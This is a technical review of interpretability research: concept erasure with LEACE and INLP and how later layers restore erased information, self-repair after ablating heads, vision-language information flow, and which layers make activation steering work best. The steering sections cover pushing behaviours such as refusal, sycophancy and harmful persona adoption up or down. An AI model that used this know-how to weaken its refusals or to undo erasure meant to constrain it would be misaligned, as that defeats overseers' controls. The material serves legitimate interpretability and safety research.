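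Choosing a layer for each image didn't help much by itself either. Wang and Lu trained another selector that could do this but learned only from the final results, without the locality and withdrawability scores. Averaged over both datasets and networks, it scored 82.9, against 82.7 for the best fixed layer and 85.6 for Evidence Reset. This is fairly good evidence that the layer-by-layer measurements contain useful information about where to intervene.

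All of this comes from a single preprint. Wang and Lu studied lock-in on four datasets, but trained and tested the repair only on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, which were both built with a known shortcut. Evidence Reset needs a mask of the cue during use as well as training, so someone must already know what to remove and where it is. GroupDRO, an older training method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, needs no mask. It nearly matched the best fixed repair on Waterbirds, with a score of 91.0, but scored clearly below it on UrbanCars, with 68.9.

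### When image tokens stop mattering

Vision-language models allow a similar test, because the picture enters at its own set of tokens and the model answers in text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which feeds the output of an image encoder into a 32-layer language model. They set the residual stream to zero at every image token after one chosen layer, then asked the model about the picture. Doing this in the early layers severely degraded the answers, but doing it after layer 12, a relative depth of about 0.38, had a negligible effect.

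They concluded that information about the image moves into the text tokens in the early to middle layers. But the layer-12 figure is based on a coherence score, for which another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether the text read well. A fluent description of the wrong picture could pass. The experiment therefore shows that the model can keep writing coherent text without its late image tokens, but not that the text still describes the picture accurately.

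In a second experiment, Rajaram and colleagues added a vector to the image tokens to make the model describe a different object. The vector's influence weakened with depth, but linear probes could identify the pictured object from the image tokens throughout the network, including in layers where adding the vector had little effect.

For some questions, the image tokens matter until much deeper layers. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used activation patching on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B. They paired images that called for different answers to the same question and swapped the activations of the image tokens, the question's tokens or the final token, one layer at a time. Their score, much like W, measures how far the probability of the second image's answer rises, as a fraction of the rise from switching the image itself.

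When the model was asked where one object stood in relation to another, swapping the image tokens stopped changing the answer at intermediate layers, and swapping the question's tokens began to change it. When the model only had to name an object, swapping the image tokens kept changing the answer into the later layers, and swapping the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. The final token received information about the object directly from the image tokens.

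Salazar and colleagues replicated their key findings in other models, including LLaVA-1.5, the predecessor of LLaVA-NeXT, so a difference between model families seems unlikely to explain the contrast with *Line of Sight*. Layer 12 is better read as the depth at which one model could lose its image tokens and still write coherently than as the depth at which visual information always leaves those tokens.

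The route can also change while the task stays the same. Qwen3-VL-4B relied on the image tokens to locate a single object in pictures of simple coloured shapes, but on the question's tokens to do so in natural photographs. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also made object naming depend more on the question's tokens.

### Blocking attention in language models

If a language model's answer depends on a name earlier in the sentence, some attention layer must carry the relevant information from the name to the final position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this dependence on attention to find at what depth the transfer happens.

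A model should complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Each attention layer gives the final position a score for every earlier position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Attention knockout sets the scores for "Beats Music" to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The final position then receives no information directly from the name at that layer, and its other weights grow so that they still add up to 1.

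Geva and colleagues tested this on over a thousand facts in each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. Neighbouring layers can still carry the same information when only one layer is blocked, so they blocked a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the network. The damage should be greatest when the window covers the layers where the final position reads the name, because the final position can still read the name after an earlier window and has already read it before a later one.

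Blocking the subject's name had the greatest effect in the middle to upper layers, where it lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which specifies the relation ("is owned by"), lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the peak in earlier layers. The model seems to move the relation to the final position first, then use it to retrieve the answer from the name.

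The information that reaches the final position is often the answer itself. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues translated each attention layer's contribution at that position into vocabulary words. For 68.2% of the facts, at least one layer's top word was the answer, and these layers coincided with those where blocking the name did the most damage. After these layers, changing the activations at "Beats Music" would probably come too late for many facts, because "Apple" has already reached the end of the prompt.

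The activations at the subject's name still hold information about the subject when this happens. Geva and colleagues also translated the vector at the name's last token into words and checked how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share kept rising with depth and reached nearly half.

Later work complicates the account of how the fact builds up at the subject. In GPT-2, cancelling ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's last token cut the share of related words by about 88%, while cancelling attention parts cut it by less than 30%. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way* (2025) instead found that early attention layers contributed more than MLPs at that token in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. This difference concerns the stage before the answer leaves the subject, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the depth at which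 that happens.

### Blocked routes and backup copies

A knockout can fail to reveal a route that the model normally uses. Salazar and colleagues blocked the final token from reading the image tokens at every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. The model's accuracy at naming objects did not fall, although the patching experiments had shown that it normally gets the object's identity by this route.

The question's tokens held a spare copy of the information about the object. When Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random noise, but supplied the question's activations from a run with the real photograph, it still named the object correctly in 82% of cases. The model does not normally rely on this copy, but can use it when it cannot get the information directly from the image. This resembles the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found in a text-only model, except that here the model recovers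 almost completely.

Removal at the image tokens can therefore succeed or fail depending on what replaces the original activations. Swapping in the activations of a different object changes the answer, because the new object overrides the spare copy. Blocking the final token from reading the image tokens leaves nothing to override the copy, so the model still gives the original answer. Someone who wanted the model to stop recognising an object would have to intervene on the question's tokens as well.

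### Removing information after it has moved

A low W means that replacing activations at the cue's original positions no longer undoes its effect. Wang and Lu say explicitly that this doesn't make the effect irreversible. A replacement that works exists at every layer of their classifiers. Replacing the activations at all positions with those from the cue-free partner image gives the remaining layers exactly what they would have received from that image, so W must be 1. The number of positions that have to change may grow with depth, which fits the finding that larger masks remain effective at deeper layers.

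Information that entered through an image can sometimes still be removed from the text positions instead of the image positions. When Qwen3-VL-4B had to say where an object was in a natural photograph, swapping the question's tokens in the middle layers with those from a run on another image moved the answer almost completely to the one for that other image.

It is harder to remove the information without removing anything else, because by the late layers of the vision transformer, the class token contains information about both the bird and the background. Wang and Lu's partner image has the same bird, so replacing the original image's whole class token with the partner's would change the background's influence while keeping the information about the bird. Without such a partner image, one would have to separate the bird information from the background information within a single vector.

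## If a concept is erased at one layer, do later layers restore it?

Linear erasure removes from a vector whatever a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen property, such as the background, and changes the rest as little as possible. But later layers process what is left and can restore the property. In one astronomy model, an erased property was readable again half a layer later.

### From repeated projection to a single formula

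*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. A researcher trains a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations, projects out the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats with a new classifier until none beats chance. One round is often not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the property.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates,

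(p + s, s),

where p is the property to erase and s is an unrelated feature. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives p exactly, so a classifier will use that difference. Projecting it out leaves (s + p/2, s + p/2), from which a new classifier can still guess p correctly 75% of the time. Another round leaves (0, 0). The property has gone, but so has s.

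*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes projecting out the direction between the average vectors of the two groups. In the example, the averages are (1, 0) when p is +1 and (−1, 0) when p is −1, so a single projection deletes the first coordinate, which removes p and leaves (0, s). In experiments on word vectors, one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

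The method of *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change that does the job. For a property with one numerical value, the formula is

r(x) = x − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ].

Here μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and σ lists each coordinate's covariance with the property. The bracket in the numerator is, up to scale, the best linear prediction of the property from x. LEACE subtracts σ in proportion to that prediction. In the example, σ is (1, 0) and the prediction is p itself, so the result is (s, s). The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for deleting the first coordinate.

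After the subtraction, every coordinate has zero covariance with the property. Any linear prediction made from r(x) then has an average squared error of

variance of the property + variance of the prediction + (difference between their averages)².

No linear predictor, even one trained from scratch on the erased activations, can do better than always predicting the property's average.

LEACE needs to remove only one dimension for such a property, whereas INLP often needs to remove several dozen. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a related method, SPLINCE, which adds the requirement of preserving the activations' covariance with a task the user wants to keep.

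### What a linear eraser leaves behind

Linear erasure guarantees only that linear predictors cannot recover the concept at the layer where the eraser runs, on data like those used to fit it. The next layer is nonlinear, so it may recover the concept from information that a linear probe cannot use.

A dataset might contain the short reviews "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" in equal numbers. If a is +1 without a negation and −1 with one, and b is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", a review is favourable when the product ab is +1. Neither a nor b alone predicts ab, and both have zero covariance with it, so no linear probe can read ab from them. LEACE therefore has nothing to remove and leaves the activations unchanged.

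An MLP can compute the product easily, because

ab = |a + b| − 1.

Two ordinary neurons are enough to compute |a + b|. One outputs a + b when that is positive, and the other outputs −(a + b) when that is positive. The MLP writes their sum to the residual stream, where a linear probe can read it perfectly.

The same can happen after a successful erasure. If layer 8 has written ab along a direction of its own, LEACE removes that direction and probes fail. But a and b are still there, so layer 9 can write ab again. To prevent this, an eraser would have to remove a or b too, and the model may need both for other purposes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), whose method also targets nonlinear classifiers, reports a trade-off of this kind, in which the property became harder to recover as the eraser kept fewer dimensions.

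### Recovery within one attention step

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) follows an erased property through AION-1, a transformer trained on astronomical observations. The version studied has 12 layers and about 300 million parameters, and it receives an image of a galaxy and nine numbers, mostly brightness measurements. A small added network predicts the galaxy's redshift from the final activations. Redshift is the stretching of the galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, and it indicates the galaxy's distance.

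They erased spatial extent, measured by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small fixed aperture. They averaged each galaxy's activations over all tokens after layer 1, fitted LEACE to those averages, and applied the eraser to every token during the run. They then trained new linear probes at each later stage and tested them on 13,551 other galaxies. As a control, they fitted an eraser to shuffled values of extent, which removes one direction unrelated to the property. The scores below are R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting a constant.

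| Stage | Extent, normal run | Extent, after erasure | Redshift, normal run | Redshift, after erasure | Redshift, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1, where the eraser ran | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After layer 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| After layer 2's MLP | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| After layer 6 | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.890 | 0.852 | 0.884 |
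| After layer 12 | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Layer 2's attention restored the property almost completely. The averaged activations had no covariance with extent when they entered that layer, so any covariance afterwards came from what attention added.

A likely reason is that the guarantee applied only to the average over tokens. Suppose one token holds +p and another holds −p. Their average is always 0, so an eraser fitted to averages removes nothing, but attention can still recover p by weighting the two tokens unequally. Extent depends on how the light near a galaxy's centre compares with the light further out, so different parts of the image could well have encoded it differently. Zhang and colleagues note that the guarantee does not constrain single tokens, and that their probes can't show whether the model recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one.

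The redshift scores are harder to explain. The loss in score fell from 0.105 immediately after the erasure to 0.006 after layer 2's attention, then grew to 0.054 by the last layer. It grew because the score rose by only 0.048 over those later layers, compared with 0.095 in the normal run. Zhang and colleagues describe the overall change, from 0.105 to 0.054, as a partial recovery.

Later layers therefore made about half their usual progress, even though a probe could read extent nearly as well as before. Perhaps the restored version lay along directions that the later layers' weights don't respond to, or the eraser removed something else that those layers need. The control lost only 0.011 by the end, so removing arbitrary directions does much less harm. However, the control matches the real eraser only in the number of directions removed, and may remove less of the activations' variance.

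These losses also come from newly trained linear probes. They don't show how much the network that normally predicts redshift would have suffered.

### Erasing at each layer of BERT

The AION-1 experiment erased information at only one depth. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) applied LEACE at each of the 12 layers of BERT-base, an early language model, to remove negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Billa measured success by how much the erasure reduced the distance between the activations of minimal pairs, sentences that are nearly identical except for the concept. The table gives this reduction as a percentage. As a control, Billa erased random directions, matched to remove a similar amount of energy from the activations. At these layers, the control changed the distance by less than 1% on average.

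| Layer | Negation | Sentiment | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 6.8% | 7.2% | 3.9% |
| 11 | 9.9% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

A single direction held more of each concept at layers 9 and 11 than at layers 3 and 6. But removing that direction still left about 90% of the distance between a negated sentence and its partner at layer 11, and about 97% at layer 3. Some of the remaining distance reflects different words, but later layers might also use what remains to rebuild the concept. Billa does not report whether they do. Finding out how restoration depends on depth would require erasing the concept at each layer in turn and probing all the layers after it, as Zhang and colleagues did for one layer.

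Billa also checked whether each erasure harmed the tasks that should depend on the concept and spared the others. Eight of 11 checks passed. One failure involved a negation task on which BERT scored 96.3% before the erasure. Billa says the score was too high to detect a drop, but it had plenty of room to fall. BERT may have been able to do the task without the erased direction, or later layers may have restored the information the task requires.

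In another check, erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%, while erasing it in the deeper layers slightly raised accuracy on average. Billa presents the erasure analysis as supporting evidence rather than a main result, which seems right.

### Amnesic probing and concept scrubbing

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses erasure to test whether a model needs a property. The researcher removes a property such as part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT's activations, passes the result to the layer that predicts words, and measures how much the predictions change. The main finding was that BERT did not necessarily use a property for its predictions, even when a probe could detect it with high accuracy.

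If a concept is erased just before word prediction, no later transformer layer can restore it. If it is erased in a middle layer and the predictions stay the same, the model may not need the concept, or later layers may have rebuilt it.

A change in the predictions can also be misleading. Amnesic probing used INLP, and *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reports that most of INLP's effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer read the property. So some of the damage may come from losing other information, like s in the example above.

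Because INLP removes so many dimensions, the researchers behind amnesic probing could intervene at only one layer at a time. LEACE removes few enough to run at every layer, a procedure that its inventors call concept scrubbing:

1. Fit an eraser to the activations at the first layer.
2. Apply it and pass the erased activations on to the next layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the activations that result, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

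Erasers need to be fitted in layer order, with the earlier ones already switched on, because each erasure changes the activations that later erasers receive. Fitting them all on the normal model would be quicker, but if layer 9 wrote the concept along a new direction whenever layer 8's copy was missing, an eraser fitted to the normal run would remove the wrong direction. In *LEACE*'s tests of scrubbing part of speech from language models, perplexity was lower with the LEACE eraser than with SAL, another linear eraser, in all seven comparisons.

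Scrubbing prevents each layer from passing a linear trace of the property to the next, but a layer can still compute the property internally. The erasers act on the input to each layer, so the last layer can still work out ab from a and b and use it in the output. Good performance after scrubbing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't need the property. Poor performance may partly reflect the combined distortion from a dozen or more erasers, so a fair test also needs a control run that removes an unrelated direction at every layer.

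### Self-repair can restore an answer without the information

Studies of self-repair remove a component's contribution rather than a concept, and they measure the score of the model's answer rather than what a probe can read. A model might recover the answer without recovering the information it lost.

McGrath and colleagues distinguished a layer's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the answer's logit if everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. If a layer adds 2.0 to the logit but ablating it lowers the final logit by only 0.6, changes in later layers have made up the other 1.4, or 70%.

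The experiment used resample ablation, which replaced a layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because these layers mainly produce inputs for later ones. The last few layers have few layers after them that could compensate. Compensation was most regular between these two groups, peaking at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' response.

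The source of the compensation also changed with the depth of the ablation. Later attention layers contributed considerably after earlier ablations, but when layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of the compensation came from late MLPs lowering the favoured answer's score less than usual.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention part. They used ordinary text instead of factual prompts and defined

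self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Self-repair occurred for many later-layer heads in models of several sizes and families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

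Part of this repair involves no later layer at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its length, S. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 10, the lost contribution is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the division alone makes up 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda checked the ratio for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The stream became shorter on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

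They estimate, as a rough indication, that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. In their introduction, they instead describe its contribution as possibly 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

In a second mechanism, later neurons counteract earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to an answer's logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Both papers call the subtraction "erasure", and Rushing and Nanda call its disappearance "anti-erasure". Neither term refers to the kind of concept erasure that LEACE performs.

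A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. For one late head in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP, restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons responded depended on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in both directions, so these few explain only part of the compensation.

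Backup heads come closer to restoring what an ablated head supplied than rescaling or the loss of a subtraction, neither of which restores it. When GPT-2 small has to choose between two names, certain heads copy the correct name to the output. If an experimenter disables those heads, later backup heads copy it instead. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the usual heads receive, the backup heads began copying the name.

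Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and that many layers each correct some of its remaining error. If the name were still missing, a later head would then supply it. This account is speculative, and they also give evidence against it. Heads that carry out some basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired.

### How to tell why a property came back

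A property that a probe can read again after an erasure may have returned for at least four reasons.

| Cause | What happens in a later layer |
|---|---|
| Recomputation | The layer rebuilds the property from other information that survived at the same position |
| Copies elsewhere | Attention brings in the property from positions where it survived |
| Redundancy | The layer adds its own version of the property, as it does in every run |
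| Active compensation | The layer adds more of the property than usual because the earlier version is missing |

These causes overlap. Recomputation and copying describe where the information came from, while redundancy and compensation describe whether the later layer changed what it does. For example, if a layer rebuilds ab from a and b in every run, both recomputation and redundancy apply. Separating all four causes takes two experiments.

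To find where a restored property comes from, a researcher can erase it at one position and then block that position from attending to any other in the following layers. If the property still returns, the model must have rebuilt it from what survived at that position. If it doesn't, the information probably came from other positions. The researcher also needs to block attention without erasing the property, to check that blocking alone doesn't make it unreadable.

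Researchers can test whether a later layer changed its behaviour by measuring how much of the property it adds in a normal run and after the erasure. A larger amount after the erasure suggests compensation, while equal amounts suggest redundancy.

Freezing gives a similar test for ablated heads. The researcher ablates the head but holds all later components at their outputs from the normal run, so they cannot compensate. Rushing and Nanda froze everything except the final normalisation to measure its share of the repair. Freezing works less well after concept erasure, because the frozen outputs may still contain the erased property.

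In AION-1, the heads of layer 1 encode a galaxy's extent redundantly. A probe trained on the best single head predicted extent with an R² of 0.767, and a probe trained on the other eleven reached 0.771. Replacing the galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness lowered the R² of the model's redshift predictions from 0.931 to 0.556, so the model did depend on extent. Zeroing the best head changed the redshift R² by less than 0.002, so that ablation alone would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't depend on extent.

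The cause of the recovery after LEACE is less certain. Extent returned before layer 2's MLP had run, so that MLP can't have recomputed it. The simplest explanation is that information survived in individual tokens, and one could test this by fitting a separate eraser for each part of the image. If layer 2's attention still restored extent after that, it would have to use something other than linear traces in those parts.

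The probe scores also don't show whether layer 2's attention did anything unusual after the erasure. In the normal run, a probe could already read extent so easily after layer 1 that its score had little room to rise, even if layer 2 added its own version. Comparing what layer 2's attention writes with and without the erasure would settle this.

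## At what depth does activation steering work best?

Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream and depends on later layers to turn it into different text, whereas later layers can undo an erasure. When researchers have tested one layer at a time, steering has usually worked best between about 35% and 70% of the way through the network. Methods that steer several layers at once have sometimes worked best later than that, or across the whole network.

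### The average difference between paired examples

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024) introduced a widely used recipe, known as CAA. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied it to seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. For each behaviour, Raj had between 204 and 900 questions, each with one answer that showed the behaviour and one that showed the opposite. The procedure has four steps:

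1. Run the model on a question followed by the answer that shows the behaviour, and save the residual stream after layer l at the answer's position. Call this h⁺(l).
2. Do the same with the opposite answer to get h⁻(l).
3. Subtract the second from the first and average over all N questions:

   v(l) = (1/N) Σ [h⁺(l) − h⁻(l)].

4. When the model answers new questions, add a multiple of this vector at layer l to every token from the start of the answer:

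   x′(l) = x(l) + α v(l).

The subtraction cancels whatever the two runs share, such as the topic of the question. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it.

The same direction can also be projected out. If u is v scaled to length 1, the projection is

x′ = x − (x · u) u.

Suppose x · u is 3 at one token and 0 at another. Adding 2u changes these values to 5 and 2, while projecting out u changes both to 0. Projection can remove only what earlier layers have already written, but addition can introduce a trait the model has not produced. The two operations may therefore work best at different depths.

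Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a third operation, which they call activation capping:

x′ = x − min(x · u − τ, 0) u.

Despite its name, this version sets a minimum of τ. If τ is 5, a value of 3 rises to 5 and a value of 7 stays the same.

### Sweeps over single layers

Raj searched for the best layer in two stages. The first tried every layer with α at +1 and −1, and found the layer where the probability of the answer showing the behaviour differed most between the two settings. The second tried nine values of α, from −2 to 2, at the nine layers centred on that one. A layer's score was the largest increase in the probability plus the largest decrease. For example, if steering could raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.65 or lower it to 0.30, the score would be 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35.

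| Model | Number of layers | Layers selected | Relative depth | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 | 13, for 5 of 7 behaviours |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 | 13, for 4 of 7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 | 13, for 6 of 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 | 18, for 5 of 7 |

Raj numbers layers from 0, so layer 13 is the fourteenth. The search could have missed a good layer far from the best layer in the first stage if steering there required a larger α. The same α is also a different proportion of the residual stream at each layer, which complicates comparing layers.

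Another of Raj's experiments avoids that last problem by fixing the added vector at 20% of the stream's usual length. It steered one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on the other six. Averaged over the four models, the other behaviours changed by about 0.036 at a relative depth of 0.42, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at six other depths between 0.25 and 0.75. A middle-depth peak therefore appears even when the vectors have the same relative size. This is a practical drawback, because in three of the four models steering works best close to the depth where it most affects other behaviours.

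### What steering costs

After choosing the layer, Raj picked the α that changed the behaviour most without lowering the model's score on any of three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, HellaSwag and a set of science questions) by more than a fixed limit. To be cautious, Raj applied the limit to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, then checked each setting on new questions.

The 56 cases covered four models, seven behaviours and two directions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, not steering was the best choice in 32 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 passed both the behaviour and capability checks. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did. Raj notes that some failures at the strictest limit may reflect statistical noise rather than real damage.

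Across all settings chosen under any limit, steering moved the probability of the behaviour by about 12 percentage points on new questions. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the effect of steering depended on the vector's direction.

Even when steering stayed within the 3-point limit on the three tests, accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems fell by about 10 points on average, although Raj used only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. In written answers, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering hallucination in either direction slightly increased it. As with layer deletion, the layer that looks best on multiple-choice questions may not be the best for writing.

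Raj's method selects the layer before using the capability tests, so the table lists the layers where steering changes behaviour most. Steering at another layer might have a somewhat weaker effect but do much less damage to the model's capabilities.

### Single layers, bands and whole networks

Lu and colleagues did take the damage into account when choosing layers. Their vector, the Assistant Axis, is a model's average activation when it answers as an ordinary assistant minus its average when it plays characters such as a ghost or a pirate. Adding the vector at one middle layer made models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. Subtracting it made them more likely to take on other identities. Qwen 3 32B, for example, sometimes invented a birthplace.

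For capping, Lu and colleagues compared bands of layers of different widths and positions in two models. The best compromise between safety and capability came from layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56–71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, roughly 0.7 to 0.9 of the way through each model. Capping at these layers reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. They chose the bands using the same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

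Lu and colleagues found that capping had useful effects only when they applied it at several layers at once. A likely reason is that layers after a single capped one can push the stream back below the floor. This might also favour later bands, since fewer layers follow them, but they did not test it. Their study differs from Raj's in the operation, the trait, the models and the criterion for success, so we can't attribute the later depth to any one of these.

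Steering a narrow band of layers also worked better than steering all of them in an experiment on writing style. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, steered Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, to write scientific abstracts in the style of particular authors. For each author, they took three abstracts, had the model write its own version of each, and averaged the differences in activations between the originals and the model's versions. They also trained a small network to predict a steering vector for each layer from the three abstracts.

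Style accuracy in the table is how often a classifier attributed the generated abstract to the right author. The last column shows how often a language-model judge preferred the generated abstract to the author's own.

| Vectors | Layers | Style accuracy | Preferred to the real abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 18–20 | 36.0% | not reported |
| Average difference | 20–22 | 35.0% | not reported |
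| Average difference | All 36 | 2.5% | not reported |
| Predicted by a network | 18–20 | 34.0% | 97.5% |
| Predicted by a network | All 36 | 35.0% | 89.6% |

The first three rows come from a validation set and the last two from a test set, each with 203 abstracts. The unsteered model scored 31.0% on the test set, because an abstract's topic often reveals its author. The gap between layers 18–20 and layers 20–22 is about two abstracts. Popp and colleagues did not test an early or late band with either kind of vector, so the experiment is evidence that steering a narrow band works better than steering all layers, but not that the middle works better than other depths.

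The collapse to 2.5% probably resulted more from the total amount of steering than from depth. Popp and colleagues suggest that the additions compound, since each vector was about a third as long as the stream it was added to. Average differences are also unsuited to being added at every layer, because each one already includes the effects of earlier layers.

Suppose that in text by the target author, each of 36 layers adds one unit of style to the stream. The average difference is then 1 after the first layer, 2 after the second and 36 after the last. Adding all of these differences gives 1 + 2 + … + 36 = 666 units, more than 18 times the natural amount, even without counting how the layers affect one another. A fair comparison would add only each layer's own contribution at that layer, or scale the vectors down so that the total is the same.

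Vectors trained together avoid this double counting and can work well across the whole network. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained vectors to reproduce the activations caused by prompts asking for sycophancy, hallucination or evil behaviour. They set the steering strength so that a judge rated the text's coherence at 80 out of 100, then scored how strongly the text showed the trait. Steering at every layer rather than one raised the average trait score from 79 to 99 in Llama 3.2 3B, from 89 to 99 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 72 to 96 in Qwen2.5 7B. A narrow band of layers is therefore safer for average differences, but steering every layer doesn't inherently break a model.

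### Where a prompt shifts the activations

An instruction such as "agree with the user" also steers a model, but the model's own computation determines at which layers. To measure this, Heyman and Vandeputte had a model write an answer with the instruction in its prompt, ran the same answer through the model without the instruction, and took the difference between the two runs' activations. The difference after layer l is the shift accumulated up to that point. To isolate layer l's own contribution, they gave that layer the shifted activations from the layer below but replaced the activations of the instruction's tokens with those from an unsteered run.

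In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer used for single-layer steering was either the last layer where the prompt made a large contribution or the one after it. The accumulated shift began to level off around the same depth. Most of the steering layers came from an earlier paper, *Persona Vectors* (2025).

This match is suggestive but not very strong. Three of the nine combinations involve Llama 3.2 3B, for which *Persona Vectors* had no result and Heyman and Vandeputte picked layer 16 themselves. They also give no numerical threshold for a large contribution, and accepting either of two neighbouring layers makes a match more likely.

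If the match holds up, it explains simply why steering can work better at one layer than at its neighbours. A vector added just after the last large contribution can replace nearly everything the prompt would have done. A vector added earlier has to make up for contributions that would normally come later, and one added later cannot affect the earlier layers that would have responded to the trait.

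Prompts also shift activations unevenly across tokens, with the largest shifts at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could go either way, and little change at many other tokens. When Heyman and Vandeputte let the steering strength vary by token, steering at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.8, almost the same as adding fixed vectors at every layer (98.9). But when coherence was raised to match ordinary prompted answers, fixed vectors at every layer still did better, scoring 91.3 compared with 74.7 for the one-layer method.

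### Why the middle layers?

The usual explanation is that later layers reshape a change made too early, and that too few layers remain to turn a change made too late into words. Popp and colleagues offer this as the likely reason for their result but did not test it.

There is some evidence for the reshaping. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the distance between the shift caused by a steering vector and the shift caused by a prompt, then divided it by the size of the prompt's shift, so an unsteered run scores 1. Single-layer steering scored above 1 at the layer where the vector was added, meaning the steered run was further from the prompted run than the unsteered run was, but it scored below 1 in later layers.

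That fall alone doesn't prove that later layers corrected the vector, because the prompt's shift grows with depth, which can lower the ratio even if the steering vector never changes. For example, if the prompt's shift has length 2 and a steering vector of length 3 lies at 60 degrees to it, the ratio is 1.32. If the shift grows to length 5 and the steering vector stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.87.

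Individual tokens provide better evidence. Heyman and Vandeputte added the same vector to every token at layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B. By layer 26, the resulting shift varied from token to token, in a pattern that had begun to resemble the one caused by a prompt. The layers in between must have changed the shift, although the paper shows this for only two examples. In this case, the change made the steering more like a natural instruction, so it isn't necessarily a reason to avoid early layers.

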